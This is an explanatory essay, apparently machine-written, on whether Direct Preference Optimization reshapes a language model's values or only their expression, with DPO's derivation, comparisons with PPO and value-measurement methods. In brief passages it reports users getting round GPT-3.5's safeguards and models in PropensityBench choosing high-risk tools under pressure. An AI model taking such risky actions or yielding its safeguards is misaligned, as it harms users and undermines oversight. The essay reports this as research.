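# Direct Preference Optimization: does it change a model's values or only their expression?

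## The question: expressed values and what lies under them

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains large language models on judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers use it late in training to make a model more helpful or less toxic, or to move its answers toward some positions. A common view holds that this kind of training changes the values a model expresses but not whatever lies beneath them. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) states this view in passing, saying that the training after a model's first stage reshapes style and format, "leaving the underlying value representations largely intact". The paper cites earlier work for this claim and does not test it. The claim is hard to assess because "underlying" can refer to at least three things, and a finding about one of them may tell us little about the others.

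### How a model comes to answer as it does

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers adjust a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it predicts each next word or piece of a word from the ones before. They use a very large body of text written by people with many different views, so the resulting base model can continue a vegan pamphlet about as readily as a poultry producer's trade letter. It does not yet answer questions reliably.

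The usual next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers to instructions. Preference training then uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked preferred (chosen) and the other marked worse (rejected). The classic way to use these pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that scores any answer by predicting how much people would prefer it. The language model then writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

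A model trained only to maximize a score can drift into odd text that scores well. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving far from the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. They measure this distance with KL divergence, which captures how much one probability distribution differs from another. DPO uses no separate reward model and trains on the preference pairs directly, with a loss that also compares the model to its frozen copy. Both methods start from a model that already responds in some way, and both tie it to that starting point. This makes it somewhat plausible, before considering any evidence, that they change only how the model's values are expressed.

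### What researchers measure when they measure values

Much of the work on preference training looks at stances. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a value, treated as a latent position behind a model's answers, from a stance, the explicit position an answer takes on a topic such as immigration. But it measures the value by averaging, over many prompts and sampled answers, the probability that the answer supports, opposes or stays neutral. Any shift in average stance therefore counts as a shift in value, so the measure can't show whether anything beneath the answers changed.

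In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) study choices between conflicting values. They adopt the psychologist Milton Rokeach's idea that values are standards that guide action and show most clearly under challenge. They describe a scenario in which an agent must choose between two actions, each recommended by a different value. They treat a value as a function from scenarios to actions.

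A model's choices in scenarios may not match the priorities it states in the abstract. Economists have long distinguished stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which show in their choices, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. *Mind the Gap* (2026) measures the two in very different ways. For the stated ranking, the model answers bare questions about which of two values matters more, for every pairing of 16 values. For the revealed ranking, it chooses actions in some 3,000 dilemmas. Each choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other, and a chess rating system converts these results into ranks. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites several studies in which the two kinds of ranking diverge, and one, by Rozen and colleagues, in which the apparent coherence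 of a model's values depended strongly on how the researchers elicited them.

A third approach measures the network's internal activity. Liu and colleagues compute a "persona vector" for each value by averaging the activity on answers that support the value and subtracting the average on answers that oppose it. They treat the difference as the direction for that value. This seems closer to measuring something underlying, but the researchers have the base model generate both kinds of answer for the purpose, so a model can have a clear direction for cruelty without any tendency to write cruel things unprompted.

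### The machinery behind the old answers

An invented example helps distinguish the meanings of "underlying". Suppose a model plays down animal welfare after SFT. When a user asks whether the state should ban cages for laying hens, it replies that cheap eggs matter more. Its developers then run DPO on 5,000 preference pairs about farming in which the chosen answer sides with the hens. The model's answer now supports the ban.

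On one reading, the underlying structure is the internal machinery that produced the old reply. Most language models today are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. The residual stream is the running vector of activations (the numbers the network computes while it processes a text) that each layer reads from and adds to. A neuron is a unit inside a layer that responds to some pattern in the stream by adding a vector to the stream. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to find a direction that represents a concept, such as "this passage dismisses animal suffering". Activation patching means copying activations from one model or run into another to see what they cause. A steering vector is a fixed direction that researchers add to a model's activations to shift its behaviour.

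If DPO worked only on the surface in this sense, the parts that produced the dismissive reply would still be there after training, and a small addition elsewhere would suppress or outweigh them. Several observations would support this. A probe fitted to the old model would still work on the new one. The neurons that pushed toward "cheap eggs matter more" would still write the same vectors into the residual stream, only less often. Undoing a small, identifiable change would bring the old reply back. A broken pathway would count against it. To test for one, researchers patch the old model's activations into the new model at the place where they used to decide the answer. The pathway is broken if the new model's answer stays the same because its later layers no longer respond to those activations as they did before.

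A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Patching and steering intervene on the activations, so they give evidence about causes. But if a steering vector makes the trained model dismissive again, that result is informative only when compared with a control, in which a vector of the same size is applied to a model that never had a dismissive leaning. If that model also becomes dismissive, the return of the trained model's old reply does not show that any of its earlier leaning survived training.

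### Ability and disposition

A model can have all the machinery it needs to produce something without being disposed to produce it. The forum post *thinking about propensity evaluations* gives the example of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that usually refuses to write harmful or discriminatory content but does so when users get round its safeguards. A model can also be disposed to do things it couldn't do on its own. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag et al. gave models simulated access to powerful tools and put them under pressure, for example by making resources scarce. The models often chose high-risk tools whose effects they could not have brought about unaided.

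Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) make this distinction precise in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*. They treat both capabilities and propensities as dispositions, meaning properties defined by what a system would do under given conditions. An unbroken wine glass is fragile, for example, because it would break if struck hard enough. To measure a disposition, one holds the system fixed, varies the conditions, and records the probability p(v | π, θ), where v is the behaviour, π the relevant features of the situation and θ the properties of the system. For a capability, the relevant features are those that make the task harder, while for a propensity they are those that make the behaviour more or less inviting, such as how the request is justified, whether the user seems vulnerable, and whether anyone appears to be watching.

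A model's continued ability to write insults therefore does not show that it is inclined to insult people. After DPO, the hen model may still write an excellent speech for an egg lobbyist when a user asks for one. It needs a working representation of the lobbyist's outlook to write that speech, and would need much the same representation to argue against him. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent when steering or prompting can bring it out, and absent when the model would need further training to acquire it. By that definition, a researcher who recovers the dismissive reply with a steering vector has found a latent capability. This result does not show whether the model leans that way without steering, which researchers have to determine from its behaviour.

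### Dispositions outside the training prompts

A second candidate for the underlying structure is the model's behaviour in situations unlike its training prompts. Voudouris and colleagues point out that one can measure this behaviour without understanding the mechanism, just as one can find the force that breaks a glass without a theory of glass. If the change in the hen model is only on the surface in this sense, the model would support a cage ban when a user asks about cages but revert to its earlier behaviour in other situations. For example, it would plan a school's food budget without considering how suppliers treat their hens, or summarise a report on fish farming and leave out the pages on suffering.

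Such a test is meaningful only if a tendency measured in one setting carries over to others. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that this can happen in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. They model a propensity as having an ideal range, with failures on either side. A menu planner, for example, can fail by ignoring a guest's vegetarianism or by refusing to list any meat. They pushed six families of models in both directions on four traits, including risk aversion and extraversion, and found that propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. This shows that such measurement can work, but none of the four traits is a moral value, so the result leaves open whether it works for concern about animals.

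The test is harder because a model's answers also depend on context. Trhlik and colleagues had five models choose between pairs of countries, drawn from a set of 15, on traits such as "better vibes" or "more democratic". The models answered either a bare question or in the course of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For each model and trait, the researchers compared every pair of contexts, and the choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons. The models were finished assistants, so the study does not isolate the effect of preference training. It does show that answers change with the task, and that the change need not come from an older value resurfacing.

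A lapse by the hen model in a budget exercise is therefore weak evidence by itself. A better test is to give the model the same range of tasks before and after DPO. If its answers change sharply on questions about farming and hardly at all elsewhere, that supports the surface-only claim. Finding the new concern in budgets, summaries and recipes that the preference pairs didn't cover would count against it.

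A failure to carry over could also mean that the model learned the wrong thing from the pairs. Perhaps the answers that favored the hens were also more formal. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested for this kind of confusion. It showed models a user who always preferred, for example, options that both avoided harm and used formal language, then separated the two features and had the models predict the user's next choice. Across nine models, the predictions followed the value only 30% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The test measures what models infer about a user from examples in the prompt, not the models' own values, and it doesn't involve DPO. But if a DPO training set had the same flaw, the model could learn only to be more formal, and its unchanged answers outside farming could be mistaken for evidence that its old value had survived.

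### A stable ranking of outcomes

The remaining candidate, from decision theory, is an underlying ordering of possible states of the world that the model's separate choices reflect. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such orderings in 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", showed them to each model two at a time, and had it answer only "A" or "B". The choices are coherent if they meet two conditions, completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that, for every pair, the model either prefers one outcome or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. When both hold, one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the preferred outcome always has the higher number.

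Real choices are noisy, so Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ² in place of a single number. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution: the further apart the means and the smaller the spread, the more reliable the choice. The closer this formula comes to a model's actual choices, the more coherent its preferences are. Larger models were more decisive and less circular, and in the largest the chance that three randomly drawn outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1%.

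The surface-only claim predicts that DPO changes the hen model's conversation but not its ranking of outcomes. The model would argue for the ban, but when choosing between "a million hens leave their cages" and "eggs become 5% cheaper", it would pick the eggs as often as it did before DPO. That result would support the claim. It would count against the claim if outcomes for animals rose in the ranking without creating new cycles, including outcomes for fish or pigs that no training pair mentioned. The comparison also assumes that the model had a consistent ranking before training. If its choices were already cyclical, DPO had no such ranking to preserve.

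Such a test may not detect small changes. Trhlik and colleagues repeated the exercise with 50 outcomes across their five writing contexts. The broad order between categories held, but rankings within a category varied considerably. Exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region the model treats as equal to one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. If DPO doubled the weight a model gives a hen against the price of eggs, that change would be smaller than the shift in such exchange rates that a new writing task typically causes.

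A ranking also does not have to govern what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings for seven models in four domains, including saving the lives of different animal species. The rankings predicted new choices with 94% accuracy on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imagined competition whose sponsor would fund either a highly ranked outcome or a low-ranked one if the piece won. Judges who could not see the promised outcome preferred the work done for the highly ranked one in 51.2% of decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the models to do well improved the work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, so the judges were able to detect better work.

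Writing quality is only one kind of behaviour, and Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did agree with the advice they gave about donations and with what they refused to do. The hen model's ranking and its conduct therefore need separate tests, since DPO could change one without changing the other.

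## How DPO trains on preferences without a separate reward model

Like RLHF, DPO aims to produce a model that gives answers people prefer while staying close to its reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do this without training a reward model or running a reinforcement learning algorithm. They solved the RLHF objective mathematically and rearranged the solution so that the language model's own probabilities could replace the reward. DPO therefore acts on the probability a model gives to whole answers, compared with the probability the reference model gives them. The derivation includes no term for values or for the internal processes that produce an answer.

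### A model of how people choose

People disagree about which of two answers is better, and the same person may choose differently on another day. The derivation therefore starts from a statistical account of choice, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y), a number for how good people find the answer. The probability that they prefer y₁ to y₂ is then

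p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

where σ now stands for the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing.

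Classic RLHF relies on the same assumption. Developers train a reward model r to minimize the average of −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) over all the preference pairs, where y_w is the chosen answer (the winner) and y_l is the rejected one (the loser).

The language model then has to earn a high reward without straying too far. Let π(y|x) be the probability that it writes answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) the same probability for the reference model. RLHF looks for the π that maximizes

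E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x) ),

where E means the average over prompts and over the model's own answers. The constant β is the price of moving away from the reference model.

### The best possible model in one formula

This objective has an exact solution, which researchers knew before DPO. Written out, the KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the model's own answers. Dividing the whole objective by −β turns the maximization into a minimization, of the average of

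log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β.

The reward can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies π_ref(y|x) by exp(r(x, y)/β). These products do not add up to 1 over all possible answers, so they do not form a probability distribution. Dividing each of them by their sum, Z(x), fixes that. If π* is the resulting distribution, the quantity to minimize becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The model has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its lowest value, zero, only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible model is therefore π* itself:

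π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

In words, each answer's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. A larger β makes the same reward change the probabilities less. Suppose the hen model could give only two answers to the question about cages, a dismissive one with probability 0.90 and reward 0, and a sympathetic one with probability 0.10 and reward 0.3. With β = 0.1, the factor for the sympathetic answer is exp(3), about 20, and its probability rises to 0.69. With β = 0.5, the factor is only about 1.8, and the probability rises to 0.17.

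Nobody can apply the formula directly to a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could write. If a model chooses among 50,000 word pieces at each step, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible answers that are 100 pieces long.

### Writing the reward in terms of the model

The step that makes DPO possible is to read the formula backwards. Given a reward, it yields the best model. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a given model would be the best one:

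r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The troublesome Z(x) is still there. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. When one reward is subtracted from the other, the term β log Z(x) cancels. What remains is a formula for human preferences that contains nothing except the probabilities of two language models. Rafailov and colleagues replace the ideal model π* with the model in training, π_θ, where θ stands for its weights, and fit it to the preference pairs exactly as one would fit a reward model. The DPO loss is

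L = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ],

with the average now running over the preference pairs. For each pair it needs four numbers, the log-probability of each answer under each model.

It is tempting to say that DPO abolishes the reward model, but the reward is still there in implicit form. The quantity

r̂(x, y) = β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

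plays the part of the reward in the loss, and anyone who has both models can compute it for any answer. The code that Rafailov and colleagues published returns these implicit rewards alongside the loss. They also proved that the substitution costs nothing in generality. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same best model, so one can treat them as equivalent. Each family of equivalent reward functions contains exactly one that has the form of r̂, provided that β is positive and the reference model gives every answer some probability above zero.

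The implicit reward measures how much DPO changed the model's probability of giving an answer, though it is easy to misread as a measure of what the model values. If the hen model gave a certain answer 90% of the time before DPO and still does afterwards, that answer has an implicit reward of zero, even if it reveals a lot about the model's outlook.

### One pair, worked through

Training lowers the loss in small steps, each of which follows the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest as the weights change. For DPO the gradient is

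∇L = −β E[ σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) · ( ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x) ) ].

The second bracket raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The σ term in front is a weight that is close to 1 when the implicit reward strongly favors the rejected answer and shrinks toward 0 as the reward shifts clearly toward the chosen one, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong.

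Rafailov and colleagues regard this weight as important. They tried a simpler method, unlikelihood training, which makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely without using the weight. When they used it to train a model to summarize forum posts, the model ended up repeating the word "when".

This example uses one of the hen model's preference pairs, with β = 0.1. The log-probabilities use natural logarithms and are negative, with lower values meaning less likely answers.

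| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −40 | −38 |
| Log-probability after training | −41 | −49 |
| Change | −1 | −11 |
| Implicit reward (0.1 × change) | −0.1 | −1.1 |

Before training, the model is identical to its reference, so both implicit rewards are 0. The loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693, and the weight in the gradient is 0.5. Every pair starts with these two values, whichever answer the model initially makes more likely. In this example, the model initially makes the rejected answer, which favors cheap eggs, about seven times as likely as the chosen one, because their log-probabilities differ by 2.

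After training, the margin between the implicit rewards is −0.1 − (−1.1) = 1.0. The loss has fallen to −log σ(1.0) = 0.313 and the weight to 0.27. Read as a prediction about people, a margin of 1.0 means a 73% chance that someone would prefer the chosen answer to the rejected one.

Yet the chosen answer has become less likely, by a factor of about 2.7. The margin comes entirely from the rejected answer, which is now about 60,000 times less likely than before. The loss would have been the same if the chosen answer had risen from −40 to −30 and the rejected one had stayed at −38. Since the formula uses only the difference, the loss can fall without the model becoming more likely to write the answers people chose.

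### The two pipelines side by side

RLHF with PPO needs two training runs after SFT, one for the reward model and one for the language model. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that PPO also needs a critic, a network that estimates how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can tell whether an answer did better or worse than usual. PPO therefore keeps four networks in memory, while DPO needs only the model being trained and the reference model. Because the reference model never changes, developers can compute its log-probabilities in advance and then work with a single network.

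The last row of the table gives the main settings Xu, Fu and colleagues chose for each method in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024).

| | RLHF with PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Networks in the main run | Language model, reference model, reward model, critic | Language model, reference model |
| Source of answers | Fresh samples from the model throughout training | A fixed set of preference pairs |
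| Prompts without human labels | Usable, since the reward model scores the answers | Not usable |
| Settings in Xu and colleagues | β of 0.1, separate learning rates for language model and critic, batches of 512 in four parts, sampling temperature, limits on reward scores, two kinds of normalization | β of 0.1, one learning rate, batch size |

PPO's results depend heavily on its extra settings. When Xu and colleagues used PPO with batches of 64 to train Code Llama 34B, a model for writing programs, its success rate on introductory programming problems fell from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalization, larger batches and a slowly updated reference model raised the rate to 44.4%. A team without the time to find those settings might reasonably have concluded that PPO harms performance.

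Some newer reinforcement learning methods need less computation than PPO because they do without the critic. The survey lists several, including GRPO, which compares a group of answers to the same prompt. These methods still have to generate text during training, which is slow.

### The original experiments

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters, which were small even then. They measured the quality of the models' answers but not the models' values.

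In the first task, GPT-2-large was trained to continue the openings of film reviews with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier replaced human judges, so the true reward was known exactly. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and formed six preference pairs from each set. They compared methods over 22 training runs, plotting reward against KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier's scores. This is surprising because the two methods pursue the same objective.

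The second task was to summarize Reddit posts using GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared each summary with one that a person had written. DPO's summary won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, each at a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always takes its most likely next word. At higher temperatures, PPO's results could fall to the level of the base GPT-J model, while DPO's held up much better. Human raters who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO 58% of the time. GPT-4's verdicts matched theirs in 67% of cases, about as often as the raters agreed with one another (65%). On news articles, which neither model had seen in preference training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

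Of the three tasks, dialogue comes closest to values. Rafailov and colleagues tested it using Pythia-2.8B and a dataset of 170,000 conversations from Anthropic, labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's own chosen answers. It roughly matched the more compute-intensive method of sampling 128 answers and keeping the one a reward model scores highest. The comparison with PPO is weak because the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to do better than the base Pythia model, so they used the best of 128 answers as a rough stand-in.

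### Later comparisons with PPO

In two larger studies in 2024, PPO outperformed DPO. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the same Anthropic dialogues and scored the results with a reward model that was not used in training. The SFT model scored 0.532, the DPO model 0.611 and the PPO model 0.718. When GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts, it preferred PPO's on 42 and DPO's on 30, and rated the rest as ties. Human judges preferred PPO's answers 45 to 29.

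The gap was far wider on hard programming tasks. Given 1,000 attempts and ten submissions per problem on CodeContest, a set of competition problems, Code Llama 34B solved 15.2% after SFT, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO. Much of what it wrote after DPO was meaningless. Test cases showed whether a program worked, so the usual complaint that a flawed reward model misled the training does not apply to these tasks.

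Xu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason, a proof that every solution PPO can reach also minimizes the DPO loss, while DPO can reach some solutions that PPO cannot. In their example there are three possible answers, and the reference model never gives the third. A single preference pair ranks the first answer above the second. A model that never gives the second answer and gives the third 90% of the time has a perfect DPO loss, even though the third answer doesn't appear in the preference data. PPO could not produce this model, because its penalty rules out any answer to which the reference model gives zero probability.

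As stated, the example proves little about real language models, which almost never give an answer a probability of exactly zero. It also falls outside the conditions of Rafailov and colleagues' theorem. A small simulation by Xu and colleagues is more convincing. With eight prompts, eight answers and incomplete preference data, DPO raised the probability of one answer that appeared in no preference pair from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept such answers rare, because it samples from the model during training and applies the KL penalty to whatever the model writes. Training the hen model with DPO on pairs about farming could therefore also shift answers that appear in no pair, in directions nobody had judged.

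The other study found a much smaller difference. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model already carefully trained with SFT, and ran both methods on five preference datasets. PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, but by an average of only 0.7 points over 11 benchmarks. It was 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness.

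The choice of data mattered much more. Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 datasets, and the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the model before preference training. The lowest score came from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers vote on pairs of anonymous answers. Training on votes from 2024 cut the model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, so the researchers suspected that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. On an earlier set of votes, DPO lowered the safety score to 67.3 and PPO lowered it to 79.4. Scores for factual knowledge stayed within about a point of one another across the datasets. So DPO could greatly change how the model handled toxic requests while barely changing what it knew. This fits the distinction between disposition and ability, but the benchmarks do not show whether the change in disposition was shallow.

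Comparisons on equal data tend to miss one advantage of PPO. Its reward model can score answers to any prompt, so developers can train for a specific skill without collecting new labels. Ivison and colleagues raised a language model's accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, from 46% to 62% by using a reward model with 70 billion parameters and prompts from the GSM8k training set.

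### Who writes the answers in the pairs

One likely reason the two studies differ so much is how closely the preference pairs resembled what the model would have written itself. In reinforcement learning, the model that acts is called the policy, so a pair is on-policy if the model being trained wrote both answers and off-policy if the answers came from other models or from people. PPO is on-policy throughout because it keeps sampling new answers from the model during training. DPO can start with on-policy pairs, as in the original outline, where the reference model writes the answers and people label them. Even then, the pairs slowly go out of date because the answers stay fixed as the model changes.

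Developers often reuse public datasets, whose answers may look nothing like their own model's. In that case, DPO adjusts the probabilities of texts the model would almost never produce, and it can affect the answers the model does produce only through generalization. To reduce this mismatch, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen answers when they had no SFT model that matched the dataset.

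Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on preference pairs about safety, starting from a model whose SFT had used a general set of instructions. After DPO, only 55.4% of its answers were safe, compared with 99.5% after PPO. When they first fine-tuned the model on safe answers from the preference data, DPO reached 71.8%. They then switched to iterative DPO, in which the latest model writes new answers, a reward model labels them, and training restarts with the latest model as the reference. The share of safe answers was 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, although the answers remained much less helpful than PPO's.

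Iterative DPO trains on the model's own answers, but it also replaces the original labels with a reward model's and trains for longer, so the improvement can't be attributed to on-policy data alone. Xu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on programming tasks, where they varied only the starting model. Code Llama 13B solved 0.24% of problems on average when they ran DPO straight after pretraining, and 12.8% when they first used SFT to bring the model closer to the preference data. PPO's results hardly depended on the starting model, at 13.8% without SFT and 15.1% with it.

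Iterative DPO also requires a separate reward model (or a steady supply of human labels) and slow text generation between rounds, both of which DPO was meant to avoid. It is better seen as a compromise between DPO and PPO than as a minor variant of DPO.

### DPO in 2025 and 2026

Some developers use DPO and reinforcement learning in turn. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose training data and intermediate versions are public. Its Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These rewards come largely from checks such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The developers found that reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after SFT.

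They also use DPO mainly to improve skills, whereas earlier work, they note, mostly treated preference training as a way to align models with human values. Their SFT model had stopped benefiting from imitation, and further training on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, made it worse. So they paired the same texts with much poorer ones and ran DPO on the pairs. The idea, known as delta learning, is that a model can learn from the gap in quality between two answers even when imitating the better one no longer helps.

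For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, the DPO stage raised the score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 66.2 to 70.7 and on a programming benchmark from 75.8 to 81.9. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges general answers, the score rose from 69.1 to 78.6. Precise instruction-following fell slightly on one benchmark, from 83.9 to 80.6, before reinforcement learning raised it to 89.0. The safety score barely changed, from 64.8 to 65.3.

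The pairs help explain that pattern. The prompts for this stage include about 19,000 on mathematics, 23,000 on programming and 12,000 on safety, and each pair mainly contrasts a capable model's response with a weak model's. If such a stage leaves a model's values mostly unchanged, the reason may be that the pairs contained little about values, so the result would not show that DPO is unable to change them.

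Later models have reused Olmo 3's preference pairs. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), from the Olmo developers, describes a preliminary assistant with a different network design, whose training ends with DPO on these pairs rather than with reinforcement learning. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) covers a mixture-of-experts model, in which each word piece passes through only some of the network's parts, called experts. Its developers used the pairs made for Olmo 3's smaller Think model, in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. At first, DPO left the model less accurate than it was after SFT, although the same recipe had caused no such loss in a conventional network. After the developers switched off two mechanisms that spread work evenly among the experts, DPO improved the answers without harming the model's reasoning.

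All of these pairs are off-policy, since other models wrote both answers, but training on them worked. This seems to conflict with what Xu and colleagues found. One possible explanation is that the chosen answers resembled the data Olmo 3 had already seen during SFT, since much of the reasoning in that data came from QwQ-32B, a model from the same developer as Qwen3.

DPO stages are also deliberately short and use low learning rates. For *WildTrace* (2026), researchers outside the Olmo project repeated the SFT and DPO stages of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model. They ran SFT twice through its data at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵, and DPO once through its pairs at a peak rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, eighty times lower. The Instella-MoE developers likewise used a much lower rate for DPO than for SFT. If a released model changes little during its DPO stage, the short run and low learning rate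 may therefore explain this as much as the DPO loss does.

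## What the loss function implies for values the model already has

In theory, DPO changes how often a model takes each position without adding or removing any positions. The formula for the optimal model multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that is above zero as long as the reward is finite. Any answer the reference model could give therefore remains possible, and an answer with zero probability stays at zero.

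This fits the purpose Rafailov and colleagues gave for preference training. They wrote that a model should know about a misconception that half of people believe, but should not state it as true in half of its answers. They described the task as selecting the desired behaviour from a model's much wider knowledge and abilities. But real training departs from the ideal in several ways, some of which remove the guarantee that old answers survive.

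### Same preferences, different starting points

Suppose two models are asked whether farms should keep hens in cages, and can answer only "support" or "oppose". One says "oppose" 10% of the time and the other 50%. Developers train both on the judgements of many raters, about 73% of whom prefer "oppose". In the Bradley-Terry model, that share corresponds to a reward difference of 1.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derived what perfect training would produce from such data. If α is the share of raters who prefer the chosen answer, then

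π*(y_w|x) / π*(y_l|x) = [ π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] · ( α / (1 − α) )^(1/β).

The left side gives the odds of the chosen answer after training, and the first bracket on the right gives the odds before it. With β = 0.5, the odds of "oppose" rise by a factor of e², or 7.39. The first model's share of "oppose" answers rises from 10% to 45%, so it still supports cages in most of its answers. The second model's share rises from 50% to 88%. Training multiplied the odds by the same number in both models, but someone who recorded only each model's most common answer would conclude that it had settled one model's view and failed to change the other's. The theory therefore predicts partial shifts in stance, such as those in the controlled experiments described later.

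The table applies the formula to other levels of agreement among the raters, still with β = 0.5.

| Raters who prefer "oppose" | Reward difference | Factor for the odds | Result from a start of 10% | Result from a start of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 2.25 | 20% | 69% |
| 73% | 1.00 | 7.39 | 45% | 88% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 81 | 90% | 98.8% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 9,801 | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 100% | Infinite | Infinite | 100% | 100% |

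The choice of β matters just as much. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024) puts its usual range at 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.1, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, which takes the first model from 10% to 99.96%. The probability of supporting cages would not be zero, but the model would do so only about once in 2,450 answers.

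The formula also doesn't reproduce how the raters were split. The model that starts at 50% ends at 88%, although only 73% of the raters preferred that answer. It would end at 73% if β were 1, and any smaller β exaggerates the majority. In their survey of DPO, Liu and colleagues warn of a related problem: methods that assume all raters share the same preferences skew a model toward the majority's view.

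When two answers have equal rewards, DPO in theory leaves their relative odds unchanged. If raters care only whether an answer opposes caging hens, the model's reasons for opposing it should keep their old proportions, with perhaps two appeals to food safety for every appeal to the hens' suffering. This gives some support to the claim that DPO changes only how values are expressed, since a model could adopt the raters' verdict and keep its earlier mix of reasons for it.

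*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) compares DPO run on unchanged models with DPO run on models that had first learned to imitate human answers. In every combination of model and dataset, DPO widened the margin in favor of the chosen answers and made human-written answers less likely than they had been at the start. The answers the models generated still differed depending on where training began.

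### What the preference pairs leave open

DPO's loss depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt, so the reward it learns ranks answers to each prompt without placing answers to different prompts on a common scale. For example, a model could fit every preference pair about hen cages and every pair about food prices, but the data would not determine how much egg prices may rise to free hens from cages. If the model's values form a stable ranking of outcomes, DPO's training signal specifies only parts of that ranking. The rest has to come from earlier training or from the way the network generalizes.

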